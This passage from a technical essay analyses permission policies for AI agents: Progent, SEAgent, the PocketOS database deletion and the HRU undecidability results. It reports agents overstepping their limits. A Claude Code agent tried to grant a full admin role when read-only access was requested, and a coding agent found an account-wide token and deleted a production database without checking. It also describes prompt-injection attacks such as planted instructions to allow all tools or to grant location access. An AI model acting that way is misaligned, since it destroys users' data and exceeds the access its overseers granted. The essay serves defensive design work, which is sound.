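Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. This holds even if hostile text has completely compromised the model that writes the policies, because that model can only propose policies. A company can also add fixed prohibitions that no generated policy can override.

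With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But the software in these tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's distinction had no effect on these results. They mainly show that a language model can write good narrow policies. The first policy, without any updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

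The solver matters when somebody reviews the expansions. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so there would be few to review. No attacks succeeded with manual review. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who knows about security, rejects attackers' addresses and never allows money transfers to arbitrary recipients, so this result applies to a very good reviewer rather than a typical one.

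Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. All the tests excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, on the grounds that choosing a hotel is within the agent's proper permissions.

The approach may work better when the agent's actions can be predicted from the request. That may be why Zhang and colleagues' DeepSeek agent completed so few ordinary tasks under Progent on AgentDyn, where agents have to follow instructions they find along the way. Such tasks need frequent expansions, and an attacker would ask for expansions too.

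Sometimes the task itself is to change permissions. In Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the call because the role gave far more access than the request called for.

Anthropic reports no attacker in this case, and the agent may simply have picked a role that would work. The case is one of three examples that Anthropic chose to publish about its own product, so it doesn't show how often the classifier catches such mistakes.

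A rule forbidding all role changes would have stopped the agent, but also prevented it from doing what it was asked. A better rule borrows Progent's comparison and applies it to the new role:

```
permissions(new role) ⊆ permissions(requested)
```

The request calls only for permission to read billing data, so granting the administrative role fails the check. A program can run the check without a language model once somebody has recorded the request in a form it can compare, for instance by picking "billing, read-only" from a menu. A weaker rule, that nobody may grant more permissions than they hold, would not have blocked the grant if the person asking was an administrator.

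### The token on disk at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database while working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine. The agent used the token to call `volumeDelete` through Railway's API on a production volume, the storage that held the database. The token was valid, so Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used did not.

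Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, or to one environment within it, but this token covered everything in the user's account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

The accounts differ about the backups. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote that they vanished with the volume because Railway stores them in it. According to a copy of his post kept by Readwise, the newest backup he could recover more than 30 hours later was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Both accounts could accurately describe what each side could see at the time. Railway later recovered all the data for PocketOS.

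ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Like other reasons that models give, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but policies should account for this kind of mistake.

Several rules could have stopped the deletion:

| Rule | What it would have done | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
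| Deletions wait for a reviewer | Held the call | The engine must recognize a deletion inside a web request typed into a shell |
| This task may change only staging | Denied the call | The engine must look up which environment the volume belongs to |
| A deletion needs a matching ticket | Denied the call, unless somebody had asked for the deletion | The engine must recognize the deletion, as above |
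| The agent's machine holds only staging tokens | Left Railway to refuse the call | Somebody must choose the narrow scope and remove old tokens |
| Only a gateway can reach Railway | Blocked the direct request | The network must enforce it |

The first three rules work only if the request passes through the enforcement point, so they don't help if the harness sends shell commands straight to the machine. Railway checked only the token, which gives its full authority to anyone who holds it. Railway couldn't tell from the token that the task concerned staging.

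This is the failure that complete mediation is meant to prevent, and one can write it as an addition to the formula for effective permissions. Suppose the agent can read the tokens t₁ to tₙ and use them outside the enforcement point. What it can really do is then:

```
P(reachable) = P(effective) ∪ P(t₁) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)
```

Limiting an agent to the permissions shared by the user, the agent and the task doesn't restrict what it can do with other credentials it finds. A single account-wide token gives it access to the whole account, however carefully the policy is written. Rotating old tokens and searching the agent's machine for forgotten ones may therefore do more good than adding another rule.

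The three research defences would also have been unreliable here. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them, but this case involved no attacker. SEAgent would have allowed the call by default because the graph contained no untrusted source. Progent could have blocked it if the policy for the staging task listed the permitted shell commands, but the version that runs as a separate proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. PFI treats all tool results as untrusted by default, so using a token from a file would have triggered a question. This check would fail if the company had marked local files as trusted, or if the agent read and used the token within a single shell command.

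After the incident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This would help however a request arrives, because the service applies the delay. Under the reversibility classes, a permanent deletion becomes restorable during that period. Someone still has to notice the deletion in time, and the token used for the deletion must not be able to shorten the delay.

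Railway also offers a server for agents that uses short-lived tokens, limits access to chosen projects and provides a fixed list of tools. An agent connected to this server could still find an old token on the same machine and call the ordinary interface, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in claiming that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

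### Reaching a forbidden result through permitted writes

The shop's policy forbids the agent from changing a customer's password but allows it to change the phone number. Suppose a stranger who has taken over a customer's email submits a ticket asking for a new phone number, and the agent makes the change. The stranger can then click "forgot password" on the shop's login page and receive the code by text message, even though every call the agent made was within the rules.

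Progent wouldn't catch this if its policy allowed phone changes, since the set of allowed calls never grows. It also wouldn't catch repeated refunds unless the policy counts them. The engine's decision D(q) covers only a single request q, and a series of permitted requests can have a combined effect that nobody would have permitted.

The steps of an escalation can also be spread across requests. Ji and colleagues describe a search result that contains the instruction "grant location access on next request". If the agent retains the instruction but the defence starts a new graph for each request, the graph won't link the later call to the search result. SEAgent therefore clears both the agent's context and the graph after every request. When a memory component brings back an old entry, that entry's connections are also restored in the graph.

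This seems right in principle, though it may make the agent lose earlier information. With the memory component on, the share of correct calls in API-Bank's two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, and the average over all tasks fell from 72.97% to 68.29%.

It would be convenient to have a program that takes any set of rules and determines whether some sequence of steps leads to a forbidden permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), proved that no such program can exist for the general case. Their model has a table A with a row for each subject (a person or program) and a column for each object. The cell A[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has over object o. Commands change the table. Each command may first check for certain rights and then carries out a series of primitive operations, of which there are six, as Langweg, in *HRU Harrison Ruzzo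 Ullman Model*, lists them:

- entering a right into a cell or deleting one
- creating or deleting a subject
- creating or deleting an object

The safety question asks whether a given subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object, starting from a given table and using the given commands. The answer to whether a program can settle it depends on the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Can one program answer the safety question for every system of this kind? |
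|---|---|
| The general model | No |
| Commands that never delete anything | No |
| Commands with only one primitive operation each | Yes |
| A fixed, finite set of subjects, objects and rights | Yes, by trying every possible table |

Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, lists the second result, for what it calls the monotonic case. A later lecture, Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, explains the third. If a command can do only one thing, it can't create an object and give somebody a right in the same step. All new subjects then look alike, and the program needs to consider adding at most one. (The original paper's proof of how hard this case is contained an error, which Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected.)

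The last row follows from counting possible states. With 3 subjects, 4 objects and 2 rights, the table has 24 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2²⁴ possible states, about 16.8 million, which a computer can search quickly. Each further entry doubles that number, so a large company's table would have far too many states to search this way, even though the question remains decidable.

"Undecidable" therefore describes the family of systems as a whole, and an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which a program can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. The undecidability result also doesn't affect the solvers in Cedar Analysis, ActGov or Progent, because they check single requests under a fixed policy or compare two policies,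 and don't have to follow permissions through a series of changes.

At first sight the shop looks easy, because its agent can't grant roles. But the shop's rules also depend on tickets. Support staff may change a customer's record only while that customer has an open ticket, so opening a ticket has the effect of granting a right. If the shop gave the agent a tool for opening tickets, one could write it as a command in the model:

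```
command open_ticket(staff, customer, ticket)
  if   "support" in A[staff, shop]
  then create object ticket
       enter "write" into A[staff, customer]
```

It contains two primitive operations, so the proof for one-operation systems doesn't apply. The shop's system may still be decidable, and it is small enough for a person to work out the consequences. The example shows how a tool that seems to handle ordinary data can change who may do what. An engineer looking for escalation routes should check which tools can write to each field that a rule reads.

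Even that check would miss the phone number, because none of the engine's rules use it, although the login page does. To find the problem, the shop has to trace the number into a system that the agent never uses. It can then remove "phone" from the list of safe fields, or refuse password resets by text message for two days after the number changes and send a warning to the old number.
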